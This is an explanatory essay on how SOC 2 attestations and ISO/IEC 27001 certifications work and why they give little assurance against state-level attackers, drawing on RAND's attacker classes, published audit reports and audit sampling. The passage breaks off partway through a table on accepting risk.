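# Why commercial security certifications say little about resistance to state attackers

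## The certificates, the attackers and the question

Companies use security certificates and audit reports to show outsiders that an independent party has examined how they protect information. When a hospital wants to store patient records with a cloud supplier, or a ministry wants to use a supplier's AI model, it asks early in the purchase how secure the supplier is, and the supplier sends back a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Some customers use such reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits*. Suppose the buyer is worried that a foreign intelligence service could steal what the supplier holds. To judge how far the two documents address that worry, the buyer needs to know who produces them, for whom, and how capable an intelligence service is.

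### The certificates

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud host or a payroll processor. A control is a rule, process or technical measure meant to reduce a security risk, such as requiring two-step login. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched SOC 2 in 2011. Customers had often asked their suppliers for a report under an older auditing standard, SAS 70, which dealt only with controls that bear on a customer's financial statements. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) explained that the new report was for controls over five other subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The supplier hires a certified public accountant, and its management decides which services and which of the five subjects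 the examination covers. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that its controls meet the AICPA's general requirements, the Trust Services Criteria. The accountant then gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period that management chooses.

The supplier is thus the accountant's client and pays for the work, although the profession's ethics code requires the accountant to set the fee (Journal of Accountancy, *SOC engagements*, 2026). The report is for a restricted group of readers. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators, provided that they know enough about the system to understand the report. In the carefully worded report that the managed-services provider ANS (2025) published,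 the controls are there to give "reasonable assurance that its service commitments and system requirements were achieved", where service commitments are the promises that a supplier has made to its own customers.

ISO/IEC 27001, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for an information security management system, which consists of the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its security. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) is deliberately generic so that it applies to organisations of any type or size. Each organisation tailors its treatment of risks to its own needs, but none may claim conformity while leaving out a requirement in the standard's main clauses. According to ISO (2022), conformity means that an organisation has put in place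 a system to manage its security risks.

ISO does not certify organisations; separate firms, called certification bodies, perform the audits and issue the certificates. A national accreditation body may vouch for a certification body's competence, but ISO notes that accreditation is optional and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The organisation under audit pays the certifier. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, discusses a clause in the rules for certifiers that treats paying clients as a potential threat to impartiality. Anyone may read a certificate and can look up accredited ones in an international database.

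Four other names often appear beside these two on a company's security page:

- SOC 3 is a shorter report on the same subjects as SOC 2, without the detailed description of controls, which a company may publish freely.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for a management system that governs how an organisation develops or uses AI.
- PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's set of security requirements for businesses that store, process or transmit card data.
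- FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing and authorising the cloud services that federal agencies use.

### Attestation and certification

What companies commonly advertise as "SOC 2 certification" is an attestation, which is an independent auditor's signed opinion on statements that a company's management makes about its own controls. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, so that a reader can judge whether a particular failure matters for the service in question.

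A certification is a certifying body's formal finding that an organisation meets a published standard. The buyer of an ISO/IEC 27001-certified service typically sees a certificate of a page or two and has to ask for anything more.

Standards bodies use "attestation" in a wider sense than accountants do. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines attestation as issuing a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met, and certification as attestation by a third party, so every certificate is an attestation. A note to the definition adds that this assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. People commonly call both kinds of document certificates, which does little harm as long as the buyer remembers that an accountant's report gives an opinion on a company's own statements, while a certificate in the strict sense records a finding against a standard.

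### State attackers and the levels of protection

An intelligence service has more staff, money and patience than an ordinary thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of how AI developers could prevent theft, gives rough numbers for the difference. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. For each class, it defined a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop an operation of that size. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept both scales unchanged.

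| Class of operation | Staff, time and budget | What the attackers start with | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted mass attacks | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
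| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 can likely stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
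| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

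In these terms, a state attacker is an OC4 or OC5 operation, which a government runs or directs and which has the means to pursue a single target for a year or longer. The classes describe operations rather than countries. The same agency may send a team of a hundred against one company and a thousand against another. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are few. A buyer who asks whether a state could break in therefore has to judge how high a priority the target would be for that state.

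The budgets in the table also understate what a target faces, because they cover only one operation. A government that already has listening posts, stolen credentials and a stock of unpublished software flaws can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND gives some indication of the scale of this investment: American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations for 2020, and the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China employed more than 175,000 hackers.

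The scale is approximate. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, with each class including the abilities of those below it. Its experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never become public. The security levels are also defined in terms of likelihood. Some standard state operations may still succeed against a system at SL4, and the wording for SL5 is weaker still. RAND offers the levels as a way to match defences to attackers, and says they are not a compliance regime.

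### What a state might want to steal

Sellers hold many things of interest to a foreign government, from personal records to industrial designs. An AI developer's model weights are an unusually clear example. Weights are the learned numbers of a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Producing them takes enormous computing power, large datasets and extensive research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The resulting weights are stored in one or more files, which already totaled terabytes for models of that generation.

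Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. RAND listed only two other things the thief would need: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. In 2024 it put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from them. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The thief can also train the model further for new purposes, so having the file gives them what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an immediate, deployable capability. The developer cannot undo the loss. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

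For a state, the attraction goes beyond saving money. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force that works with security staff at AI companies, takes as its main case a developer close to automating AI research. A model able to do that work could speed up the development of better models, with large economic and geopolitical effects. Governments would then have strong reasons to acquire it or to keep a rival from having it, so the draft plans for an OC5 attacker.

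### Three claims about security

Suppose now that the seller's documents list two-step login for every engineer who can reach the valuable files. A buyer can take this to support any of three claims:

1. The control exists. The company has adopted the rule and installed the software that enforces it.
2. The control works as described. Throughout the past year, say, no engineer could log in without the second step.
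3. A determined attacker would fail to get the files.

People easily confuse these because "the company is secure" can mean any of them, but each requires different evidence. A policy document and a look at the settings may be enough to show that the control exists. Showing that it works requires records covering a period of time, or an attempt to log in without the second step. Neither kind of evidence establishes whether an attacker would fail, because an attacker who meets a sound login page can instead bribe an engineer, tamper with software that the company is about to install, or use a zero-day (a software flaw that is unknown to its maker and has no fix). RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories and warned that extra investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another.

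The claim that an attacker would fail is also incomplete without a description of the attacker. A company's controls may stop a lone professional with $10,000 but not an intelligence agency with a hundred staff and a year to work.

The claims are still related. An audit that leads a company to fix a missing or broken control makes an attacker's work somewhat harder. How much harder depends on the other routes to the same files and on whether the attacker has the means to take them. The buyer's question about the foreign intelligence service concerns the third claim, so the answer depends on how far a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate supports that claim.

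## How a SOC 2 examination works and what it tests

A SOC 2 examination compares a company's controls with management's own description of them. Management also chooses which system the examination covers and writes the controls, so two companies with quite different protections can both pass.

### What management prepares

Management first writes a description of the system, covering the infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures that deliver a particular service. It also defines the system's boundary, which sets the scope of the examination. Under the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), an examination may cover an entire organisation or only part of it, such as a subsidiary or division.

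The description also lists the company's service commitments to its customers. Discourse (2026), which hosts online forums and publishes its SOC 2 report, promises among other things to take "industry-standard security precautions" against malicious technical attack. Its auditor therefore assesses whether the company's controls make it reasonably likely to keep this promise. A company that promised to withstand foreign intelligence services would face a harder examination, but SOC 2 does not require companies to promise that.

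SOC 2 has 61 Trust Services Criteria, and the 33 on security apply in every report, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe. Seventeen of the 33 restate the principles of COSO 2013, a framework for internal control in any kind of business, and cover matters such as board independence, assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. The other 16 cover system access, daily operations, software changes, business disruption and suppliers.

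The SOC 2 criteria all state their aims in broad terms. One calls for access measures that protect against threats from outside the system, and another calls for monitoring to detect signs of malicious acts. None specifies how capable the attackers are that these measures must stop.

In an earlier edition of its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), the AICPA acknowledged that applying the criteria "requires judgment". It therefore adds "points of focus" to each criterion, characteristics that a company or auditor may consider. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that a company's controls need not address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself.

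Management then writes its own controls, maps each to one or more criteria, and finally signs an assertion. The attestation standards, as reproduced in O'Reilly's *Appendix B Definitions of Terms*, define an assertion as any declaration about whether the matter under examination accords with the criteria. For example, Discourse's managers confirmed, to the best of their knowledge and belief, that the description was accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and had worked throughout the year.

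### What the auditor does

The AICPA's attestation standards set the auditor's task. According to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the main standard, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement, and then give a written opinion. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the report. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, but not certainty.

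SOC 2 uses "reasonable assurance" at two levels. Management states that the company's controls give reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments, and the auditor seeks reasonable assurance about that statement. A favourable opinion therefore means the auditor is reasonably confident that the controls make it reasonably likely that the company meets its commitments.

Auditors have four kinds of test for a control. For a rule that requires two-step login and the prompt removal of former employees' accounts, they would work as follows:

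- Inquiry: the auditor asks the responsible staff how the rule operates.
- Observation: the auditor watches an engineer log in.
- Inspection: the auditor reads the login settings, or the records of recent departures.
- Reperformance: the auditor carries out the control again independently, for example by comparing a list of leavers with the active accounts to see whether the company had removed the right ones.

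Inquiry is the weakest kind of test, because it depends on what staff know and are willing to say. Schellman, which audited Discourse, defines only inquiry, observation and inspection in its report. Nearly all its tests are inspections, and wherever it questioned staff about a control, it also inspected evidence. One inspection comes close to reperformance, because the auditor looked for a sample of departed employees in the lists of active users. All four kinds of test compare the company's conduct with its own description. None requires the auditor to try to get past a control as an intruder would.

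An auditor who finds that a control did not operate as described records an exception. If the auditor concludes that the company still met the criteria in all material respects despite a few exceptions, the opinion is unqualified, often called a clean report. The auditor gives a qualified opinion when the company met the criteria except for one or more stated matters, and an adverse opinion when the failures are both material and widespread. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence declines to give any opinion.

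### A published Type 1 report

Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* is public, so it serves as the example here. METR is a non-profit with about 30 staff that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The report's features are normal for the format and do not imply that METR's security is poor.

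METR holds information that a state might want. It says that collaborators give it sensitive data, including the performance, identity and even the existence of unreleased models, and that it has protected such data with code names, information silos within teams, short retention periods and encryption.

The accounting firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. It judged the design of the controls as of a single day, 1 August 2025, and signed its opinion on 16 December. By then METR had moved its main internal work from an older system, Vivaria, to a newer one, Inspect Action, which it disclosed as a change after the examination date. Because this was a Type 1 examination, the report lists the controls without test results.

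The examination covered the servers that run evaluations, the data stores, the service that connects evaluations to AI models, and supporting functions such as managing passwords and keys. It left out developer sandboxes, where engineers try out code, and accounts outside the production environment. METR keeps development logically separate from production and has a control for segmenting its network. The auditor considered the design of that control. If an intruder got into a sandbox, the platform's security would depend on how well the separation held.

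METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and excluded AWS's controls from its SOC 2 examination, an arrangement called a carve-out. METR lists no control of its own for the criterion on physical access to data centres and assigns the whole criterion to AWS, which is also responsible for destroying old hardware. The auditor states that it did not evaluate AWS's controls, and its opinion holds only if AWS applied them.

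This division of labour is sensible, since a 30-person organisation can hardly audit Amazon's data centres. METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report every year, and a careful customer would read it too. But reports that carve out the same provider may still leave different gaps. METR's report lists only physical protections as controls it assumes AWS has in place. Discourse also uses AWS, and its report adds that AWS must control who can log in to the network and virtualisation software beneath its customers' systems. METR depends on AWS for that layer too, but its list of assumed controls doesn't mention it.

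The first criterion requires a commitment to integrity and ethical values. METR addresses it with five controls, including background checks on new employees, a code of conduct they must acknowledge when hired, and annual performance evaluations. These reduce the risk of having a dishonest or careless employee. But a background check covers a person's past and cannot show whether a foreign intelligence service will recruit that person next year.

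The technical controls are more relevant to hacking. METR encrypts sensitive customer data, reviews access rights every quarter, limits remote access to an approved encrypted connection and runs an intrusion detection system. What a pass means depends on the exact wording of the control. One control requires logins to include "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys". MFA is multi-factor authentication, such as two-step login, and an SSH key is a cryptographic file that can replace a password. Because of the "and/or", a system could meet this control without two-step login. METR may well require two-step login everywhere, but this control does not establish that.

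Companies can also satisfy the same criterion with different controls. When someone leaves, METR requires that their access be removed within three days, while Discourse's control makes removal part of the termination process but sets no deadline.

The length of the list can also overstate the number of controls, because one control often serves several criteria. METR lists its continuous scanning for known software vulnerabilities under eight of the 33 security criteria, so a reader who counts rows would count it eight times.

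Insight Assurance warns that any system of controls has inherent limitations, "including the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". Schellman uses the same words in its report on Discourse. Auditors apply this language to every kind of risk, such as a manager who overrides an approval step, but it also covers skilled attackers, since much of their work is getting around controls. Both auditors warn against projecting their conclusions into the future, because conditions change and staff may stop following procedures.

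### Test results in a Type 2 report

A Type 2 report gives the reader more to work with. Schellman examined Discourse over the year from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026 and signed on 2 July 2026. Beside each control, its tables give the test and the result. Three rows, in shortened form, read as follows:

| Control | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees log in to the Discourse application with an account, a password and MFA | Inspected the application's authentication settings | No exceptions |
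| Infrastructure staff review users' access rights every quarter | Inspected the completed reviews for a sample of quarters | Staff had not performed the review in two of the four quarters |
| A third-party specialist performs an annual penetration test; management reviews the results and follows up remediation plans | Inspected the latest test report, evidence of management's review, and the remediation plans | No exceptions |

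The login result is useful evidence that the company had switched on a strong protection for the Discourse application. Engineers reach the production servers separately, with SSH keys, which the auditor covered in another row.

The second row shows what happens when a control fails. The auditor checked all four quarters of the year, and staff had missed the review in two of them. They had also missed half of the reviews of who could enter the data centres. The auditor still gave a clean opinion. Other results give some support to that judgment: none of the former employees in the auditor's sample still had an active account, and the auditor found no exceptions in its sample of requests for new access. Discourse's management responded that it had added automatic alerts, which prompt the responsible staff and escalate unfinished reviews before the deadline. The auditor gave no opinion on the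 alerts because it had not tested them.

A buyer who received only the opinion, or a badge on a web page, would not know about the missed reviews. A buyer with the full report can ask how much they matter. The report also states the period it covers, which can be much shorter than a year. Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025), for instance, covers the three months from 10 February to 10 May 2025.

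### Penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into specified systems, and it is usually short and limited in scope. It resembles an attack more than anything else in a SOC 2 report does, so the auditor's conclusions from it matter.

At Discourse, the control required a specialist to carry out a test each year, management to review the results, and someone to follow up on the repairs. The auditor inspected documents to confirm that this had happened. The control doesn't require any particular test result. If a tester had taken over the whole system, the company would still have satisfied the control as long as managers reviewed the finding and pursued a plan to fix it. An auditor who read of this would presumably look harder at the related access controls. Even so, an outsider reading the row learns only that a test took place, not which systems the testers attacked,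 how long they had or how far they got.

How much a penetration test can show about resistance to a state attacker depends on the test's scope and length. A tester who spends two weeks on a public website learns little about whether a patient intruder could bribe an administrator or tamper with a supplier's software.

A company can also pass without listing a penetration test among its controls. METR mentions penetration tests in its security commitments, but its list of controls includes vulnerability scans and no penetration tests. Insight Assurance still judged the design of those controls suitable. A scan checks systems for known weaknesses, whereas a human tester can combine weaknesses and try new approaches.

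Besides an annual test, Discourse runs a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers to report flaws and so gives many more people a reason to look for them all year round. The auditor checked a sample of the high-risk findings to see whether the company had dealt with them. But researchers in such programmes usually have to follow published rules, which commonly forbid deceiving or bribing staff.

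### What a sample can miss

When a control operates many times a year, an auditor often examines only a sample of the instances. Schellman used professional judgment to choose its sample sizes, considering factors that included the tolerable deviation rate, the rate of failure an auditor will accept. Its tables do not give the size of most samples.

As an illustration, suppose an auditor picks 25 items at random from a large population in which 5% of items have failed. The chance that the sample contains no failures is 0.95^25, or about 28%. For a failure rate *p* and a sample of *n* items, the chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives results for other rates and a larger sample.

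| Actual failure rate | Chance that 25 items show no failure | Chance that 60 items show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

An auditor who tests a sample of 25 items will probably find a failure if staff ignore the control a quarter of the time, but can easily miss rare lapses. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the auditor would need to test 59 items if the control fails 5% of the time, and 299 if it fails 1% of the time.

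Auditors usually accept this because they are judging whether a control generally works. A control that works 99 times in 100 passes that test, but an attacker can exploit the one failure. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, one of which lacks two-step login. A random sample of 25 accounts has a 2.5% chance of including it. Even if the auditor drew a fresh sample every year for ten years, the chance of ever picking that account would be only about 22%. For a 95% chance in a single year, the auditor would have to examine 950 accounts. An intruder with a list of staff and stolen passwords can try one account after another until one lets them in.

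Many controls, however, do not need sampling, because software applies them to everyone or can list every case. If one setting forces two-step login for all accounts, the auditor can inspect that setting, as Schellman did at Discourse. Schellman also inspected complete lists of administrator accounts and sometimes tested every item when there were few. Discourse's monitoring tool centrally checks the disk encryption and antivirus settings of employees' computers. The calculation for the 1,000 accounts does not apply in such cases, because a query for accounts without two-step login would find the one exception at once.

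How much this helps depends on whether the list is complete. A setting may allow exemptions, and a query covers only the systems connected to the tool. A forgotten account on an old test server outside the scope would appear in neither the sample nor the full list. Software updates pose a similar problem. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* says that most organisations have a written standard for installing them, but far fewer can prove that they meet it everywhere, including on old systems that have dropped out of their inventories. Checks by software therefore largely solve the problem of rare failures among known systems, but a patient attacker can still look for systems that are unknown or excluded.

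### How SOC 2 was changing in 2026

Auditors and the AICPA were revising SOC 2 during 2026, partly because of AI. The accounting firm EY argues that AI systems can now combine several minor flaws into a complete attack within minutes or hours. Customers may therefore no longer accept a report that merely mentions an annual penetration test with follow-up. EY expects more specific controls and deeper testing. It recommends continuous automated tests of systems exposed to the internet, periodic tests by people, and red-team exercises, in which simulated attackers also test whether the company notices and responds. It wants companies to fix critical flaws within days instead of weeks or months.

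A company that followed this advice would have a report that covered attacks in considerably more detail. However, the advice comes from a firm that sells SOC services, and the criteria do not require companies to follow it.

The AICPA proposed new criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. According to Fitzgerald, the draft cuts the total number of criteria from 61 to 50 and the number of security criteria from 33 to 20, mainly by merging overlapping ones and dropping the references to COSO. It also adds points of focus on AI risks, such as prompt manipulation and training data poisoning, and one on evaluating outside components, including software, AI models and plugins. The latter could bring some attack routes through suppliers under closer scrutiny.

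Under the new criteria, companies would still design their own controls, and the points of focus would remain optional. The criteria would apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a companion proposal to change the rules for describing the system.

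The institute was meanwhile tightening its supervision of auditors. Tim Kindem, who directs the technical side of its peer-review programme, explained why in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Some firms rely so heavily on compliance platforms, the software that collects evidence for audits, that they use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Such work breaches professional standards even when nobody has fabricated anything.

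Under the programme, accountants from outside a firm review its work. The AICPA now tells these reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. If the warning signs are present, they may select several engagements, often about five, and compare the reports with one another and with earlier years' reports. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. A firm whose examinations fall short may have to change its quality management or submit completed work to an outside party for review.

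## How ISO 27001 certification works and what it tests

A SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls, while an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier assesses its management system, mainly how the company chooses, implements and corrects its controls. According to ISO/IEC, people inside and outside an organisation can use the standard to assess its ability to meet its "own information security requirements". The organisation largely sets those requirements itself.

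### How a company chooses its controls

The company first decides whether its management system will cover the whole company or only certain functions or sections, and this sets the scope of the certificate. Clause 4.3 requires it to consider its circumstances, the requirements of customers and regulators, and where its work depends on other organisations. The certifier must check that the risk assessment extends to the boundary of the chosen scope and deals with anything shared across it, such as a database that another division also uses.

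Clause 6.1.2 then requires a risk assessment, for which the company sets its own criteria for accepting risks. The company identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates the consequences and "realistic likelihood" of each risk, compares the result with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Repeated assessments must give consistent, valid and comparable results, but the standard doesn't prescribe a formula or set a maximum level of risk.

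Under clause 6.1.3, the company chooses a treatment for each risk. ISO/IEC 27006-1, the rules for certifiers, lists the options (ISO, 2024). The company can stop the risky activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less damaging, share the risk with an insurer or contractor, or retain it "by informed choice". It also determines which controls the treatments need, and may design the controls itself or take them from any source.

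The company must then compare its controls with Annex A, a list of 93 reference controls, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. The annex covers controls ranging from staff screening to threat intelligence. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* points out that the 2013 edition called its list comprehensive, while the current edition offers "a list of possible information security controls". Finally, the company writes a treatment plan, and the owners of the risks approve it and accept whatever risk remains after treatment.

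### The Statement of Applicability

The company lists the controls it considers necessary in a Statement of Applicability. It also records why it included each one, whether it has implemented it, and why it left out any control in Annex A. A control can therefore appear in the statement as necessary before the company has put it in place.

Buyers often have to ask for the document. IBM's *ISO 27001* page, for example, offers the company's certificates publicly but treats its Statements of Applicability as confidential and supplies them on request. The Dutch software company Visma Verzuim publishes its own. Two rows of Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2025) read as follows, with the control text shortened:

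| Annex A control | Applicable | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.17: Manage how staff receive and handle passwords and other authentication information | Yes | Risk assessment | Control implemented |
| 5.18: Grant, review, change and remove access rights according to the organisation's policy | Yes | Risk assessment, contractual obligation | Control implemented |

The rows show that the company has a process for both matters, but not how often it reviews access rights, how quickly it removes them or which attackers it considered. A Type 2 SOC 2 report would add the auditor's test and its result.

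The certificate cites the version of the statement that the auditors used, but it does not certify the company against Annex A. *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), published by Hong Kong's accreditation body, HKAS, restates the rules for certifiers. Under these rules, a certificate that refers to a set of controls must state that the set served only as a reference for what the company included or left out. According to a note in the rules, a company could gain a certificate even if none of its necessary controls came from Annex A.

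### The audit and the certifiers

A first audit has two stages. HKAS's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)*, in its version for the previous edition of the rules, describes both in detail. In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents, including the scope, the security policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. They judge whether the company is ready for stage 2 and plan it.

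In stage 2, auditors examine whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They review records, internal audits and management's commitment, and check whether the controls match the results of the risk assessment. They must also determine whether the controls are in place, work, and meet the objectives the company has stated for them.

Given what stage 2 covers, the rules seem to require more than a brief look at a client's controls. The rules for certifiers also include optional guidance on reviewing each Annex A control, with a column for system testing. Specialists differ on how closely auditors look. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27006-1*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, argues that they have "only a passing interest" in a client's risks and controls, enough to confirm that the management system is running. In either case, auditors judge whether a control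 is effective by the company's own objectives, so a company that aims to stop common criminals can meet its objective without any defence against an intelligence service.

The auditors may also not see every record. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client needs to withhold any because they are confidential or sensitive. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without them, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. Otherwise the auditors work without those records, which could include details of how a company protects its valuable secrets.

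The certifier returns every year for a surveillance audit, which is narrower than the initial audit. Each visit must cover how well the system meets the security policy's objectives, any changes to the controls, and how well the controls that the audit programme scheduled for that year are working. After three years, the company needs a recertification audit, which follows procedures consistent with those of the initial audit.

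Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers that choose to seek accreditation. The rules forbid certifiers to carry out internal security reviews for clients they certify. Auditors need a university-level education or equivalent training, practical experience in information technology and security, and at least ten days of on-site audits as a trainee. The previous edition of the rules required four years' full-time experience in information technology, including two in security. The 2024 edition requires only experience "sufficient to act as auditor", which leaves more to the certifier's judgment.

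An accreditation body can suspend a certifier that fails to meet its requirements. *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gave certifiers until 31 July 2025 to show that they met the new rules. If a certifier missed the deadline, UKAS would suspend it for up to six months and then withdraw its accreditation for this kind of work. This supervision makes an accredited certificate more credible than one from an unsupervised seller, but HKAS's *Accreditation Programme for Information Security Management System (ISMS) Certification* (2017) states that accreditation does not guarantee that every certified organisation meets all the requirements.

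### How much time the auditors have

ISO/IEC 27006-1 ties the length of an audit to the number of people who work under the organisation's control. IT Governance's *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, reproduces the figures from the 2015 edition. They count auditor-days, so two auditors who work for a week use ten. The last two rows of this table are calculations that assume an eight-hour day:

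| First audit | Company of 150 people | Company of 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard time | 13 days | 19.5 days |
| Minimum time after reductions | 9.1 days | 13.6 days |
| Standard time per person | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Standard time per control, if auditors did nothing but review the 93 controls in Annex A | 67 minutes | 101 minutes |

The 2024 edition appears to have kept the basic scale. An example in *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)* (2024), from European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, also gives 13 days for 150 people.

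Certifiers can adjust the standard audit time. According to the certifier Schellman, an audit can be shorter if the client has a mature management system or low-risk processes, or if the auditors already know the client. Language barriers or a large number of applicable regulations can make it longer.

The 2024 edition also changed how certifiers count people who do identical work. They may use the square root of their number if the risk of the work allows it, as European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, determination of initial number of persons* explains. If 100 of the 150 employees are support agents who all do the same job, they can count as 10, which gives the company an effective size of 60 and cuts the standard audit time from 13 days to 10.

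Auditors have less than about an hour for each control, and the total audit time also has to cover writing the report, interviewing management and studying the risk assessment. For a typical control, an auditor has time to read the policy, question the person responsible and inspect some settings or a few records. Like SOC 2 auditors, they rely on samples and can miss rare failures. They could read the summary of a penetration test commissioned by the company, but would hardly have time to carry out a serious one themselves.

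A state's hackers have far more time than auditors. RAND's standard state operation has 100 people working for a year, or roughly 22,000 working days, compared with 13 days for the audit of the smaller company. The auditors have a different task, and they can ask to see things that an intruder would have to find. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect them to discover every route such an operation might use.

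### What happens when the auditors find a fault

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, either of the standard or of the company's own rules. If a company's policy requires a quarterly review of access rights and staff missed two reviews in the past year, as happened at Discourse, an ISO auditor could record a nonconformity. If the policy had required only one review a year, the same conduct would have met it.

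The company must then control and correct the problem and keep evidence of what it did. Certifiers usually grade nonconformities as major or minor. They normally expect the company to fix a major one before they grant or renew a certificate, but they can accept a plan for a minor one and check the result at the next visit. HKAS expects the time allowed for correction to reflect the severity of the fault and the security risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns that a company that ignores a nonconformity may lose its certificate.

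This follow-up is one of the more useful parts of certification, because someone outside the company checks that it has fixed the problem. But the findings are listed in the audit report and not on the certificate, so a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell a company with a clean audit from one that has just corrected a serious fault.

### A company that accepts the risk of state theft

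Because a company may retain a risk, it can in principle identify state attackers, decide not to defend against them and still gain a certificate. For example, a hypothetical company with 150 employees and valuable industrial designs might estimate that theft by a foreign intelligence service would cost it €40 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, an expected annual loss of €400,000. Stronger defences would cost €3 million a year and halve the chance of theft, reducing the expected loss by €200,000 a year. The company's criteria allow it to accept a risk when further treatment costs more than the loss it would prevent, so the director who owns the risk signs the acceptance.

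The wording of clauses 6.1 and 8 allows this:

| Clause | What the standard requires | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 a | Criteria for accepting risks | Compares the cost of treatment with the loss prevented |
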